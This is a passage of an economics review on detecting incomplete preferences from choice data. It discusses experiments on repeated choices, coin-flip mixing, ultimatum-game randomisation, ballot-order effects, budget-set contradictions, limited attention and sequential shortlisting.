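When the worst of three options is offered with just one of the others, the agent in the third row sometimes picks it because it is then second-best. But the agent never picks that option when all three are offered. No transitive evaluation makes this agent's picks the undominated options.

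The last row shows how little the indifference test requires. In Ok and Tserenjigmid's example, someone who picks x over y 99% of the time passes the test, although she more plausibly prefers x and occasionally slips. They therefore treat each test as a necessary condition. Failing it rules out the motive as the only explanation, but passing it doesn't establish the motive. In practice, the observer also has to estimate the probabilities from a finite number of picks. In 20 repetitions, this person has an 82% chance of picking x every time and so appearing to have a strict preference.

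#### Noise that looks like a gap

Economists often model varying choices with *additive random utility*. Each option has a fixed value plus a random error that is drawn anew on each occasion, and the agent picks the option with the highest total. Ok and Tserenjigmid prove that such an agent always passes the test for indecisiveness.

Suppose the agent values A at 0, B at 0.6 and A+ at 1.1, with an error of at most half a unit in either direction on each value. The errors can reverse the order of two options only if their values differ by less than one unit. So the agent always picks A+ over A, but sometimes picks A over B and sometimes B over A+. It picks the same options from the same menus as the person who can't compare the careers, even though its evaluation ranks all three offers.

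The frequencies may help distinguish the agent from an undecided person. If the agent's errors are independent and uniformly distributed, the agent picks B over A 92% of the time, compared with 50% for a person tossing a fair coin. But an undecided person need not use a fair coin, and if hers favours the better-paid career by the right amount, she will produce the same frequencies as the agent. The observer needs an assumption about either the errors or the coin to tell them apart.

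### When the picks change with practice

Choice frequencies are easiest to interpret if the same evaluation and strategy produce every choice. Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025), in *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*, tested whether people's choices become more consistent when they face the same problems repeatedly. Their 308 participants in Britain and Germany chose from 15 menus of two to four lotteries, and saw each menu five times. They received no feedback. They could defer a choice, which cost them 50 pence or 50 cents if the experimenters later drew that menu for payment.

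From the first round to the last, the share of participants whose choices fitted a complete and transitive ranking without ties almost doubled, to 57.5%. The share whose choices fitted expected utility also nearly doubled, to 40%, and people decided faster. Those who became consistent did better on a test of cognitive ability than those who stayed inconsistent.

Dohmen and Gerasimou also tested whether indifference could explain the remaining variation. They combined each person's five decisions from a menu into one set, so that someone who had picked each of two lotteries at least once counted as willing to accept either. About a quarter of participants had combined choices that fitted a complete and transitive ranking with ties allowed, and about half of them revealed at least one tie. In 1959 Donald Davidson and Jacob Marschak had warned that treating every reversal as a tie would "probably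 make indifference all-pervasive". Indifference didn't become all-pervasive here, because a ranking with ties still has to fit the choices from all the menus together.

Combining the rounds, though, can make a person look indifferent between two lotteries when she has in fact worked out which one she wants. This happens if she picks one in the first two rounds and the other in the last three. The improvement between the first and last rounds suggests that some people did work out what they wanted. Combining the rounds can also hide deferrals. If someone defers once and then picks each lottery twice, the combined record shows only that she accepts both, although the deferral may have been the best sign that she couldn't compare them. People rarely deferred, so this probably affects few of the results, but these are the cases in which an observer would look for gaps in people's preferences.

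### Putting a coin on the menu

A coin flip between two options is itself an option, which a person can rank above or below the other two. Under expected utility, someone who judges A and B equally good also judges a flip between them equally good, so she may accept a free flip but has no reason to pay for one.

A person *hedges* if she has a complete ranking that places a mixture of two options above both of them. Economists describe this with *convex preferences*. Under convexity, if two options are each at least as good as a third, any random mixture of them must be too. The mixture may also be strictly better than either option, in which case she would pay to have a coin flip decide between them.

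The table compares what a person might do under four explanations. In the third column, one option stays the same while the other steadily improves.

| Explanation | Picks vary when a menu recurs | Takes a free flip at several values of the other option | Pays for a flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference, with expected utility | Possibly | No, only where the two are tied | No |
| Hedging | Possibly, if she treats repetition as a way to mix | Yes | Yes, up to what the mixture is worth to her |
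| Noise | Yes, most often near a tie | Sometimes, near a tie | Only by mistake |
| Noncomparability | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly |

Noncomparability is consistent with any pattern of choices, because compatibility doesn't restrict how a person chooses between options they can't compare. Experimenters who want to detect noncomparability must assume that at least some people who can't compare the options will use the coin, and then try to rule out the other three explanations.

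#### How often people use the coin

Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva (2017) ran an experiment comparing repeated choices with offered coin flips. *Why Is Choice Stochastic?* (Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues, 2025) describes its design and reanalyses its data. Eighty participants chose between pairs of lotteries. They saw each pair three times, with other questions in between, and a fourth time with the option of paying for a coin flip. Ninety percent of participants changed their choice on at least one pair, but people chose the same lottery all three times in over 78% of cases. About 29% of participants paid for at least one flip.

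In another part of the experiment, Agranov and Ortoleva repeated each question three times in a row and told participants so. About 71% of participants still varied their choices. A change of taste is a hard explanation to defend, because little time passed between the questions and participants knew they were the same. Agranov and Ortoleva concluded that many people randomise deliberately.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues accept this as convincing evidence that people randomise when experimenters make the opportunity obvious. They add that announcing the repetitions may make participants think they should vary their answers. Noise could also produce the variation if people re-evaluate the lotteries each time.

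Agranov and Ortoleva later measured the range over which people prefer to mix. They kept one option fixed and varied the other, and each person reported where she stopped wanting one option outright and where she started wanting the other. *Difficult Decisions* (Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill, 2025) reports that many people gave large ranges, which excludes simple indifference. Agranov and Ortoleva suggested that either incomplete preferences or complete, convex ones could explain these ranges. They also noted that the two may be connected, because an agent that is cautious where its preferences are incomplete can behave as if they were complete and convex.

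### Mixing between two urns

Cettolin and Riedl looked for such a range in choices under ambiguity, where people don't know the probabilities. Two urns each held 100 red and black balls, and participants knew the number of each colour only in urn A. Each participant chose a winning colour and could earn €15 by drawing it. Over 21 decisions, the number of red balls in urn A fell from 100 to zero in steps of five, while urn B stayed the same. Participants could pick either urn or a third response, "I am indifferent between the two urns", which left the decision to a fair random device.

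Suppose someone thinks she has a 50% chance of winning from urn B. She is indifferent only when urn A also offers 50%, so she should use the third response at most once. The same applies under *maxmin expected utility*, in which a person considers a range of probabilities and evaluates each bet by its worst case. Urn B still has a single value, so she is indifferent at no more than one probability for urn A.

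Someone with *Bewley preferences* also considers a range of probabilities, but judges one bet better than another only if it is better at every probability in the range. If her range for urn B is 40% to 60%, she can't rank the urns when urn A offers 45%, 50% or 55%, so she might use the third response all three times. Cettolin and Riedl interpret repeated use of this response as evidence against indifference, despite the label on the button.

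About half of the participants used the third response more than once. Cettolin and Riedl considered several explanations that don't involve gaps in preferences. Some people respond too little to changes in probability, so 45% and 55% may feel the same to them, but a separate set of lottery choices showed that this tendency was too weak to explain the results. Another experiment replaced the ambiguous urn with a certain payment as the alternative to a lottery with known odds. Participants then hardly ever used the third response more than once, which counts against carelessness or a general inability to notice small differences. The published version, *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (2019), again reports that about half of the participants fitted a version of Bewley preferences, and that their behaviour was robust to a change in the prize.

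These controls are good evidence against noise, but they don't rule out hedging. A person who dislikes not knowing the odds may want to spread her chances between the two urns. Halevy and colleagues point out that models of complete preferences more general than maxmin can produce repeated mixing for this reason.

According to Halevy and colleagues, Cettolin and Riedl also measured how much people would pay to mix, and treated a refusal to pay anything as evidence of incompleteness. The reasoning is that someone with a complete ranking can be indifferent between the urns at only one composition. If she chooses the coin flip at several compositions, she must strictly prefer it at some of them and should be willing to pay a little for it. Someone who mixes only because she can't rank the urns needn't be willing to pay anything for the flip.

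### What complete preferences can't produce

Halevy and colleagues designed a test that limits the answers even a person who hedges can give. Their 218 participants saw pairs of shapes on a screen and could bet on which was larger, for a prize of 30 Canadian dollars. Everyone presumably prefers more money, so any difficulty in ranking the bets comes from beliefs about the shapes, not tastes.

In each round, participants compared a bet on the left shape with lotteries that offered a known chance of the prize, and then did the same with a bet on the right shape. Each participant could report either an interval or a single number, the chance at which she would switch from the bet to the lottery. If the computer drew a lottery whose chance of winning fell inside her interval, she received the bet or the lottery with equal probability. In a third question, she chose between the two bets or mixed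 them in any proportion.

Suppose a participant reports the interval from 45% to 55% for both bets. No complete and convex ranking can produce these answers if she also prefers a higher chance of winning.

1. At 55%, she accepts an equal mixture of the left bet and the lottery when she could have had the lottery outright. If her ranking is complete, the mixture must be at least as good as a 55% chance of winning.
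2. The same is true of an equal mixture of the right bet and the lottery.
3. By convexity, an equal mixture of these two mixtures is also at least as good as a 55% chance.
4. Exactly one of the bets wins, so a fair coin toss between them gives a 50% chance whatever the shapes are. The combined mixture is half this coin toss and half the lottery, which gives a 52.5% chance. It can't be at least as good as 55%.

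The first step assumes that her preferences are complete. If she can't rank the mixture and the lottery, choosing the mixture shows only that she doesn't judge it worse, so no contradiction follows. The general result also covers unequal intervals, and a further condition links the intervals to the answer in the third question.

Participants reported at least one interval in 41% of rounds. In 43% of those rounds, their answers were inconsistent with any complete and convex ranking that meets a weak form of transitivity. In about 90% of them, the answers were inconsistent with a class of models that includes maxmin and its better-known relatives. 73% of participants failed the first, more permissive test in at least one round, and 42% failed it in three or more.

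When participants mixed the bets in the third question, Halevy and colleagues could divide the rounds into three groups.

| Answers in rounds where people mixed the bets | Share of rounds |
|---|---|
| Fit indifference, with both bets valued at exactly 50% | 32% |
| Fit some other complete and convex ranking | 38% |
| Fit no complete and convex ranking | 30% |

The second group gives only an upper limit on hedging, because people with gaps in their preferences can also give answers that a complete ranking would allow. If the other assumptions hold, the third group gives a lower bound on incompleteness, since it misses people with gaps who select a single number or always bet on the left shape when in doubt.

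In a comparison that bears on noise, participants saw two squares in one round and two rectangles in another, with almost identical areas. They were about equally good at finding the larger shape, betting correctly on average 58% of the time for squares and 55% for rectangles. But they valued both bets at exactly 50% in half of the square rounds and only 18% of the rectangle rounds, and reported an interval in 32% of the square rounds and 54% of the rectangle rounds. The difference in area can't explain this. A plausible reason is that squares can be compared by one side, whereas comparing rectangles means weighing width against height, much as comparing careers means weighing several things.

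The argument still assumes convexity, so a complete ranking without it could also break the bound. It also assumes people treat each question separately. Halevy and colleagues report checks for other explanations, including confusion, occasional slips and a taste for randomising for its own sake. Slips are also an unlikely explanation because the violations were large. The upper ends of the two intervals added up to 126% on average, whereas the models related to maxmin allow at most 100%.

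They find that Bewley preferences fit better, assuming people randomise whenever they can't rank the bets. If someone thinks the left shape has a 40% to 70% chance of being larger, her range for the right shape must be 30% to 60%, so the four endpoints always average 50%. In 51% of the rounds with an interval, the average was between 49% and 51%. But the experiment wasn't designed to test this model, and anyone who reports intervals centred on 50% for both shapes will also satisfy this prediction.

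### Paying to stay undecided

Ong and Qiu (2023), in *Paying for randomization and indecisiveness*, studied a choice in which motives can conflict even though the outcomes are certain. In the *ultimatum game*, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, here €20, and the other, the receiver, accepts or rejects the offer. If the receiver rejects it, both get nothing. A receiver offered €5 may want the money but also resent the unequal split.

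The 96 receivers first accepted or rejected each possible offer from €0 to €10. They could then choose a probability of accepting each offer, in steps of 10%. Finally, for one randomly drawn offer, they stated how much they would pay, up to €2, to use their chosen probability instead of their original answer.

A receiver whose complete ranking satisfies expected utility, and who always prefers a larger share, should mix between accepting and rejecting at no more than one offer, where she finds the two equally good. She should pay nothing to mix. But 86.5% of receivers mixed at two or more offers. Of the 47 who had mixed at the unequal offer drawn for them, 31 would pay something to keep the mixture. The median price was €0.80 for those who had chosen a probability of 40% to 60%, compared with €0.20 for those between 10% and 30% and €0.10 for those between 70% and 90%.

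Ong and Qiu explain this by assuming that the receiver has two conflicting utility functions, one for money and one for fairness, and evaluates each option by the lower of its two scores.

| | Score for money | Score for fairness | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Reject | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Accept with probability 50% | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

She can't say whether accepting is better than rejecting because her two functions rank them in opposite orders, but the mixture partly satisfies both. She would therefore pay for the mixture, and would pay the most when the conflict is evenly balanced.

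The payments are strong evidence against indifference, but they don't distinguish a gap from hedging. The last column of the table ranks all three options, and someone who evaluated the options that way would make the same choices and pay the same price. Ong and Qiu describe the receiver's behaviour as complete and her underlying preferences as incomplete, a distinction that depends on their model of what produces the choices.

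A receiver with a complete ranking might also prefer the mixture because accepting with a probability of 50% punishes an unfair proposer half as much as rejecting does, and she may think that is the right amount. Ong and Qiu mention an earlier experiment by Edi Karni and colleagues in which many people gave up some of their own chance of a prize to make the procedure fairer. Such people care about the probabilities themselves, so they may choose a mixture without being undecided.

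Ong and Qiu treat willingness to pay for a coin flip as a sign of indecisiveness, whereas Cettolin and Riedl look for indecisiveness in people who choose the flip but won't pay for it. Both can be right about some people, since someone who handles gaps in their preferences cautiously may value the flip, while someone else may use it just to get the decision over with. An observer therefore has to know which strategy a person follows before inferring a gap from what they will pay.

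Mixing may also express confidence. In *Measuring decision confidence*, Qiu, Arts and Ong found that the probabilities people chose when mixing correlated at 0.86 to 0.89 with the confidence they reported in their decisions. Someone can lack confidence because two options are nearly tied, because her calculation was rough, or because she has no basis for comparing them, so the chosen probabilities don't separate noise from noncomparability either.

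### Strength of preference

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues argue that most variation in repeated choices comes from noise in how people evaluate the options. The closer two options are in value, the more easily noise reverses the choice. Psychologists have found this *strength of preference* effect in many tasks, including judgements of length and brightness.

Their reanalysis of Agranov and Ortoleva's experiment shows how easily one explanation can be mistaken for the other. Agranov and Ortoleva had divided most of their lottery pairs into easy and hard ones, and found that almost all the variation occurred in the hard ones, while differences in expected utility explained little more. But the average payoffs of the two lotteries differed by $15 to $60 in the easy pairs and by at most $7.25 in the hard ones, with no pairs in between. The labels therefore already contained most of the information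 about how close the two lotteries were.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues added 30 new pairs of lotteries to fill that gap. In their first experiment, 103 students in Zurich chose from 37 pairs four times each, with the repetitions spread out. The researchers estimated each student's utility function from 20 other choices. Afterwards, the students could mix the lotteries in each pair by choosing an urn with zero to four balls for one lottery and the rest for the other. Students varied their picks across the four repetitions in about 19% of cases and chose to mix in about 25%. Both were more common when the two lotteries' estimated utilities were closer.

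If people vary their picks to carry out a mixture they prefer, someone who chooses an urn with three balls for the first lottery should earlier have picked that lottery three times out of four. But in the 945 cases where people chose a mixed urn, the urn matched their earlier picks only 15% of the time.

Exact matching is too strict a test if people randomise separately on each occasion, because four tosses of a fair coin give two heads only 37.5% of the time. For the urns that people chose, separate random draws would match about 41% of the time. They would give the same lottery all four times in about 25% of cases, but people had chosen the same lottery all four times in 61%. Chance alone therefore doesn't explain why people's repeated choices differ from the mixtures they ask for. Many people choose a coin flip when it is offered but otherwise pick consistently.

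Choice frequencies may not reveal gaps in a person's preferences. Someone who asks for a coin flip between law and another career may still choose law every time when no coin is available. Her repeated choices would then suggest a strict preference, although her use of the coin suggests she has none.

Two further online experiments suggest that most people seldom ask for a coin flip. In one, halving all the prizes brought the lotteries closer in value and raised the use of a free flip from 4.7% to 5.5% of choices. In the other, people took a free flip 11.9% of the time, but one costing 10 to 50 pence only 4.5% of the time. Of 221 participants, 165 never paid for a flip. These figures are much lower than Ong and Qiu's, perhaps because choosing between lotteries doesn't involve weighing money against fairness. They limit how common a strong taste for hedging can be in such choices, but not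 how common gaps in preference are, since a person with a gap may see no reason to pay.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues add that incompleteness would explain their results only if people also have more gaps in their preferences near a tie. But that is a natural assumption. The person who can't compare law and music unless one pays over $1,000 more has gaps only where the offers are fairly close. Her picks between offers she can't compare vary, so an economist who fits a utility function to her choices would find similar utilities for those offers. Closeness in estimated utility may therefore be a result of the gap rather than an alternative explanation.

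One pair of lotteries doesn't fit the simplest account of noise, in which noise affects each option's value separately. The pair offered 103 points or 98 points, both for certain. With values this close, noise of that kind should have produced many reversals, but only four of the 103 students varied their picks, and only one chose to mix. In the hard pairs, where the average payoffs were about as close, people varied their picks and chose to mix about half the time.

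Alós-Ferrer and colleagues note that another kind of noise avoids this problem. A person's attitude to risk may vary from one occasion to the next, while she always prefers 103 points to 98. Her picks then vary only between lotteries that her attitudes rank in opposite orders. But suppose instead that she has all these attitudes at once and judges one lottery better only when they all agree. She then can't compare exactly those pairs, and if she chooses between such a pair by following one of the attitudes at random, her picks will have the same frequencies as if her attitude varied.

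## What population data and budget data can narrow down

In most of the experiments so far, researchers could question the same person many times. Election results and market shares record only how many people picked each option, and household budgets record what someone bought at prices no researcher chose. Such data rarely identify an evaluation, but they can rule out many possible ones.

### Bounds from shares

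*Identification of Incomplete Preferences* (Beresteanu and Rigotti, 2021) works out what an observer can infer from the share of a population that chose each option. In its model, each person has an upper and a lower utility for every option. A person judges A strictly better than B if the lower utility of A exceeds the upper utility of B, and can't compare them if the two ranges overlap. The paper assumes compatibility and that exact ties don't occur, but it assumes nothing about how people choose between options they can't compare.

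Suppose 100 people each have an offer from a law firm and one from an orchestra, and 60 take the law job. Everyone who strictly prefers law is among those 60, but some of the 60 may be unable to rank the offers. So at most 60 people strictly prefer law and, by the same reasoning, at most 40 strictly prefer the orchestra.

| Prefer law | Prefer the orchestra | Cannot rank them | Could 60 people take the law job? |
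|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 0 | Yes |
| 45 | 25 | 30 | Yes, if 15 of the 30 take it |
| 0 | 0 | 100 | Yes, if 60 of the 100 take it |
| 65 | 20 | 15 | No, at least 65 would take it |

The shares exclude the last row but neither extreme, so they put no limit on how many people have gaps in their preferences.

With three options, the totals for pairs of options matter too. Suppose 50 people choose law, 30 the orchestra and 20 a teaching job. Someone proposes that 30 people like law best, 20 the orchestra and 10 teaching, while the other 40 reject teaching but can't rank law against the orchestra. For each job, fewer people like it best than chose it. But 90 people would then have to choose law or the orchestra, and only 80 did. Beresteanu and Rigotti prove that checking every group of options this way rules out every proposal that the shares can rule out.

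Gaps in preferences also limit what an observer can conclude from a policy's effect on choices. Suppose the law firm in the second row of the table improves its offer. Five more people now strictly prefer law, five fewer strictly prefer the orchestra, and 30 still can't decide. If only five of those 30 happen to take the law job this time, its total falls from 60 to 55, even though everyone now values it more. If everyone had complete preferences, an improvement could never reduce the number who choose law. So if fewer people choose an option after a campaign for it, a planner can't conclude that the campaign made people value it less.

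### What ballot order reveals

An observer can learn more from something that affects people's choices but not their evaluations. Beresteanu and Rigotti use differences in the order of candidates' names on a ballot, which change how the menu is presented but not what is on it.

The data come from Lorain County's votes in two 2018 races for the Ohio Supreme Court. The ballots didn't state the candidates' parties, and the order of the names rotated between precincts. In one race, Donnelly's estimated vote share was 67.5% in precincts where that name came first and 64.9% where it came second.

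If ballot order changes nobody's judgement of the candidates, the share of voters who strictly prefer Donnelly is the same in both kinds of precinct, so it can't exceed Donnelly's lower vote share, 64.9%. Likewise, Baldwin, the opponent, got 32.5% where Donnelly was listed first, so at most 32.5% strictly prefer Baldwin. These limits add up to 97.4%, so at least 2.6% of voters have no strict preference. In the other race, being listed first added 3.3 percentage points, so the minimum is 3.3%.

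This is a minimum because it counts only as many people as ballot order visibly moved. It misses voters who can't compare the candidates but always choose the shorter name. The reasoning also holds if ballot order changes some people's judgements, as long as it changes votes by more than it changes judgements.

The result shows less about incompleteness than Beresteanu and Rigotti conclude. They infer that some voters have incomplete preferences only by assuming that ties don't occur. An indifferent voter could also choose the first name listed, and a tie seems a natural description of someone who has never heard of either judge. The estimates are also less certain than the exact bounds suggest. Beresteanu and Rigotti leave sampling error for later work, and they report that in other Ohio counties the effect of being listed first was sometimes large, sometimes small and sometimes negative.

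#### Voters who left the race blank

About a quarter of the people who went to the polls didn't vote in either of these races, compared with roughly 1% to 5% in the six statewide races where the ballot listed the candidates' parties. Beresteanu and Rigotti find it plausible that these people couldn't compare the candidates. If so, at least 27% of everyone who turned out had no strict preference in the Donnelly race. Without any assumption about the people who abstained, the minimum falls to 2%. Nearly all of the 27% therefore depends on an assumption about why people decline to choose, and people in the postponement experiments had several possible reasons for declining.

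None of this sets a minimum on how many voters have a strict preference. To get a minimum, Beresteanu and Rigotti assume that registered Democrats and Republicans consider only their own party's candidate, and count all of them as preferring that candidate, even though a voter who never considered the opponent hasn't judged the opponent worse.

The paper also examines what happens if undecided people follow a definite rule, minimising the most they could later regret. With two options, they pick the one whose range of utilities has the higher midpoint. The share choosing each option is then exactly the share of people for whom it has the higher midpoint. The shares still don't show how many people strictly prefer each option, because everyone chooses by a complete ranking of midpoints, whether or not there are gaps in their preferences. Such people also wouldn't respond to ballot order, so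 the Ohio voters who did respond must have been choosing in some other way.

### Assuming which options each type can pick

In *Identifying Behavioral Types*, Kops, Manzini and colleagues (2026) look for conditions under which the choice shares from a single menu determine exactly how many people of each type there are. They assume the observer knows which options each type might pick. In their application to incomplete preferences, everyone shares one ranking of the options, which the observer knows. People differ only in how far apart two options must be in that ranking before they can tell which is better.

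Customers are choosing among four savings accounts, W, X, Y and Z, listed from best to worst. A customer who can rank them all takes W. One who can't rank neighbouring accounts might take W or X, one who also can't rank accounts two places apart might take W, X or Y, and one who can't rank any of them might take any account. Suppose 63% of customers choose W, 23% X, 10% Y and 4% Z.

Only people who can't rank any of the accounts choose Z. If they choose evenly among the four, they make up 16% of customers, because a quarter of them choose Z and Z's share is 4%. Another quarter of them choose Y, which explains 4 of Y's 10 percentage points. The other 6 points come from people who choose evenly among W, X and Y, so that group makes up 18% of customers. Repeating the calculation for X and then W gives the third column of the table.

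| Accounts the person might choose | Evaluation | Share if all choose evenly | Share if those who rank nothing lean towards better accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | Ranks everything | 40% | 36% |
| W, X | Cannot rank neighbours | 26% | 18% |
| W, X, Y | Ranks only W above Z | 18% | 6% |
| W, X, Y, Z | Ranks nothing | 16% | 40% |

Kops and colleagues prove that such a calculation works for almost all choice frequencies exactly when the observer can match each type with a different option that the type sometimes picks. The calculation always works if there is only one such matching, as here, and always fails if there is none. For example, if two types choose only W, their choices from this menu cannot distinguish them.

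They call the required knowledge purely qualitative, meaning that the observer knows who might pick what but not how often. That is enough to tell whether the calculation has a single answer, but the observer needs the frequencies to carry it out. In the last column of the table, people who can't rank anything choose W 40% of the time, X 30%, Y 20% and Z 10%, while the others still choose evenly. The four accounts get the same shares as before, but the group that ranks nothing is now 40% instead of 16%.

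Still, the assumption of a common ranking is useful even without the frequencies. Anyone who can rank all four accounts takes W, so the 37% of customers who took something else must have gaps or ties. Beresteanu and Rigotti's bounds would allow the share of customers with gaps or ties to be zero, because a person who took Z might like it best. But the common ranking requires that no two people disagree about which option is better, which would be reasonable for savings accounts with similar terms, though not for careers in law and music. Kops and colleagues also treat options that are close in the ranking as "incomparable or indifferent", so the sizes of the groups don't distinguish gaps from ties.

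#### Following the same people

The observer can estimate the frequencies too by recording the same people's choices on several occasions. Suppose a quarter of shoppers pick the worse of two brands. Perhaps half of all shoppers can't rank the brands and pick the worse one half the time, or perhaps no shopper can rank them and each picks the worse one a quarter of the time. Of those who picked the worse brand, half will pick it again on the next occasion in the first case, but only a quarter will in the second. Kops and colleagues prove that, if the groups differ enough in what they might pick, an observer can generally recover each group's size and choice frequencies from three occasions.

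This requires each person's choices to be independent from one occasion to the next, given their type. If shoppers who can't rank the brands choose by habit, everyone who picked the worse brand will pick it again. The observer would then conclude that only a quarter of shoppers can't rank the brands and that they always take the worse one, even if no shopper can rank them. The assumption is doubtful for people, because people who repeatedly chose between the same lotteries were much more consistent than independent coin tosses would have been.

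### Budgets with two goods and with three

A longer record of one person's purchases can show contradictions, and their form may indicate which assumption about preferences has failed. The weak axiom rules out contradictions between two purchases, and the generalised axiom also rules out contradictions that run through three or more. With two goods, this extra condition makes no difference, because any longer contradiction includes two purchases that contradict each other.

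The reason is easiest to see with three purchases of apples and bread, L, M and R, ordered by their proportion of apples. Suppose the shopper bought L when she could afford M, M when she could afford R, and R when she could afford L. Some mixture of L and R contains apples and bread in the same proportion as M.

1. If M is larger than this mixture, the mixture costs less than M, and so less than L, at the prices when she bought L. The mixture's cost is an average of the costs of L and R, so R must also have cost less than L. She therefore bought L when she could have had R with money left over, and bought R when she could afford L.
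2. If M is no larger than the mixture, she could afford M when she bought R, because she could afford both L and R. But she also bought M when she could afford R. Apart from exact ties in cost, these two purchases contradict each other.

The circle could also run in the other direction, but the argument is the same. It fails with three goods because a mixture of L and R need not contain the goods in the same proportions as M. At these prices, for example, the earlier shopper who spent $22 on each of three occasions would make a circle with no contradictory pair:

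| | Prices of apples, bread, cheese | Bundle bought | Cost of (4, 1, 1) | Cost of (1, 4, 1) | Cost of (1, 1, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | $4, $1, $5 | (4, 1, 1) | $22 | $13 | $25 |
| Tuesday | $5, $4, $1 | (1, 4, 1) | $25 | $22 | $13 |
| Wednesday | $1, $5, $4 | (1, 1, 4) | $13 | $25 | $22 |

#### The experiment

Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2025), in *Ever Since Allais*, used three goods to separate the two kinds of contradiction. The goods were assets, one for each of three equally likely events, and each asset paid one token if its event occurred. Each of 168 students in California chose a combination of assets from each of 50 budgets, using a three-dimensional graph. The researchers paid each student for one budget, drawn at random.

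Someone who ranks every pair of bundles should satisfy the weak axiom, even if the rankings form a cycle. Dembo and colleagues therefore interpret a pair of choices that violates the axiom as a failure of completeness. They interpret choices that form cycles but include no such pair as a sign of complete but intransitive preferences.

- 27 students (16%) had no contradictions of either kind.
- The other 141 all had at least one contradictory pair.
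- 23 students also had circles that contained no contradictory pair, but nobody had only circles of that kind.

So complete but intransitive preferences can't account for any of the inconsistent records. This counts against theories in which people rank any two risky prospects by how much they expect to regret each choice, because such rankings can be cyclic but can't produce contradictory pairs of choices.

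Dembo and colleagues also measured the size of the contradictions. They cut all of a student's budgets by the same fraction, so that a purchase counted as preferred only to bundles that would have been cheaper by at least that fraction, and found the smallest cut that removed every contradiction. The median cut was about 3%. For all but four students, the smallest cut that removed the contradictory pairs also removed every circle.

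#### Whether contradictory pairs reveal gaps

A contradictory pair has the same structure as the crossed picks in the test with small bonuses. A student who buys A when B would have left her some money has chosen A over an improved B. If she later buys B when she can afford A, then under that test's assumptions she must find the two noncomparable. These choices rule out a tie, which the ballot data do not.

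But small errors would produce the same record. Fifty purchases form 1,225 pairs, and only four of the median student's pairs were contradictory. One careless click on a three-dimensional graph could produce a purchase that conflicts with several others. Dembo and colleagues use a measure designed to capture errors, and they treat the size of the contradictions as noise in a student's behaviour. The experiment therefore gives better evidence against complete but intransitive preferences than for incomplete ones.

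The absence of contradictory pairs doesn't show that a student's preferences are complete either, since the 27 consistent students may have settled gaps in their preferences by a fixed ranking. A circle of choices without a contradictory pair is also ambiguous, because settling gaps case by case can produce such a circle.

The results were almost the same when students didn't know the odds of two of the three events. In the data that *Ever since Ellsberg* analyses, 20 of 154 students had no contradictions. All the others had at least one contradictory pair, and 25 of them also had circles that contained no such pair. The paper takes these circles as evidence that transitivity fails as well as completeness. But if people whose evaluations are transitive but incomplete can also produce these circles, a theory that drops only completeness might be enough. Dembo and colleagues tested only theories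 with complete preferences, although an incomplete evaluation can also yield well-defined demand under standard conditions.

They suggest two other directions for new theories. A person's preferences might shift with a reference point that depends on the budget, such as the risk-free combination of assets. Or the preferences might be stable, but the person considers only some of the bundles they can afford.

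## Agents that overlook options or follow other rules

Someone who takes the orchestra seat may never have opened the letter from the law firm. If she would have judged the law job better, she has picked an option she judges worse than another on the menu. Her choice then breaks compatibility, although she made no mistake about the offers she knew of.

Without assuming compatibility, an observer can still learn something about the agent's ranking, but only by making another assumption about how the agent chooses. If the agent may overlook any option, the observer can explain every choice by supposing that the agent noticed only the option it chose, so every ranking is consistent with every record of choices.

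### Limited attention

Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012), in *Revealed Attention*, describe an agent that has a complete strict ranking and picks the best of the options it considers. Let Γ(S) be the set of options the agent considers from menu S. Their one condition on Γ is that removing an option the agent doesn't consider leaves the set it considers unchanged, so Γ(S \ {X}) = Γ(S) whenever X is in S but not in Γ(S). They call a Γ with this property an *attention filter*.

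Someone who reads only the first page of search results satisfies the condition, because nothing on that page changes when an item on the second page disappears. So does a car buyer who looks only at the cheapest, the safest and the most fuel-efficient model. The condition also holds for a person who decides which options are worth inspecting. If she has chosen not to look at X, removing X gives her no reason to look at anything new, unless she can infer something about the options from the menu itself.

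The condition lets an observer infer a preference when removing a rejected option changes the agent's choice. For example, the agent might pick X from a menu but pick something else when Y is removed.

1. If the agent still considered the same options, X would still be the best of them. So the set of options it considers has changed.
2. Removing an unnoticed option can't change that set, so the agent must have considered Y.
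3. It considered Y and picked X, so it ranks X above Y.

Masatlioglu and colleagues prove that the observer can infer only these comparisons and those that follow from them by transitivity. Any other comparison holds in some rankings that fit the agent's choices and fails in others. An agent's choices from all menus fit the model exactly when the comparisons contain no cycle.

The model can explain the *attraction effect*, which marketing researchers have often documented. For example, a shopper picks a small camera over a large one, but picks the large one when the shop adds a poor imitation of the large camera. She switches from the large camera to the small one when the imitation is removed, so she ranks the large camera above the imitation. The observer still can't tell which of the original two she prefers. She may like the large camera best and notice it only when the imitation is beside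 it, or she may like the small one best and overlook it when the shop offers all three.

The inference works only if the agent's picks are inconsistent. If they satisfy the weak axiom, removing a rejected option never changes the pick, so the observer learns nothing about the ranking. For example, an agent who picks consistently from every menu drawn from three options may hold any of the six strict rankings of them, because she may have considered only the option she picked from each menu.

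*Revealed Preference Analysis Under Limited Attention* (2022) avoids this by assuming that the agent always considers some minimum number of options. If the minimum is two, the agent considers both options in every pair, so its choices from pairs reveal its whole ranking. But then those choices cannot form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, which is one of the patterns that limited attention was meant to explain.

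### Shortlisting

Manzini and Mariotti (2007), in *Sequentially Rationalizable Choice*, instead explain such circles with an agent who considers every option but eliminates options in two rounds. The first round removes any option that another option on the menu beats by a first criterion, P₁. The second does the same to the remaining options with a second criterion, P₂, and must leave exactly one. The choice from a menu S is therefore C(S) = max(max(S, P₁), P₂), where max(S, P) is the set of options in S that nothing in S beats by P. The agent uses the criteria in the same order on every menu. Neither has to be complete or transitive, but neither can rank x above y and also y above x.

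In Manzini and Mariotti's example, a commuter has three routes to work, here called x, y and z, and road closures sometimes leave only two open. She compares routes by traffic first, then by length. She knows that y has less traffic than z, but finds the other traffic comparisons too hard to make. Route z is the shortest and y the longest.

| Routes open | Left after comparing traffic | Route she takes |
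|---|---|---|
| x, y | x, y | x |
| y, z | y | y |
| x, z | x, z | z |
| x, y, z | x, y | x |

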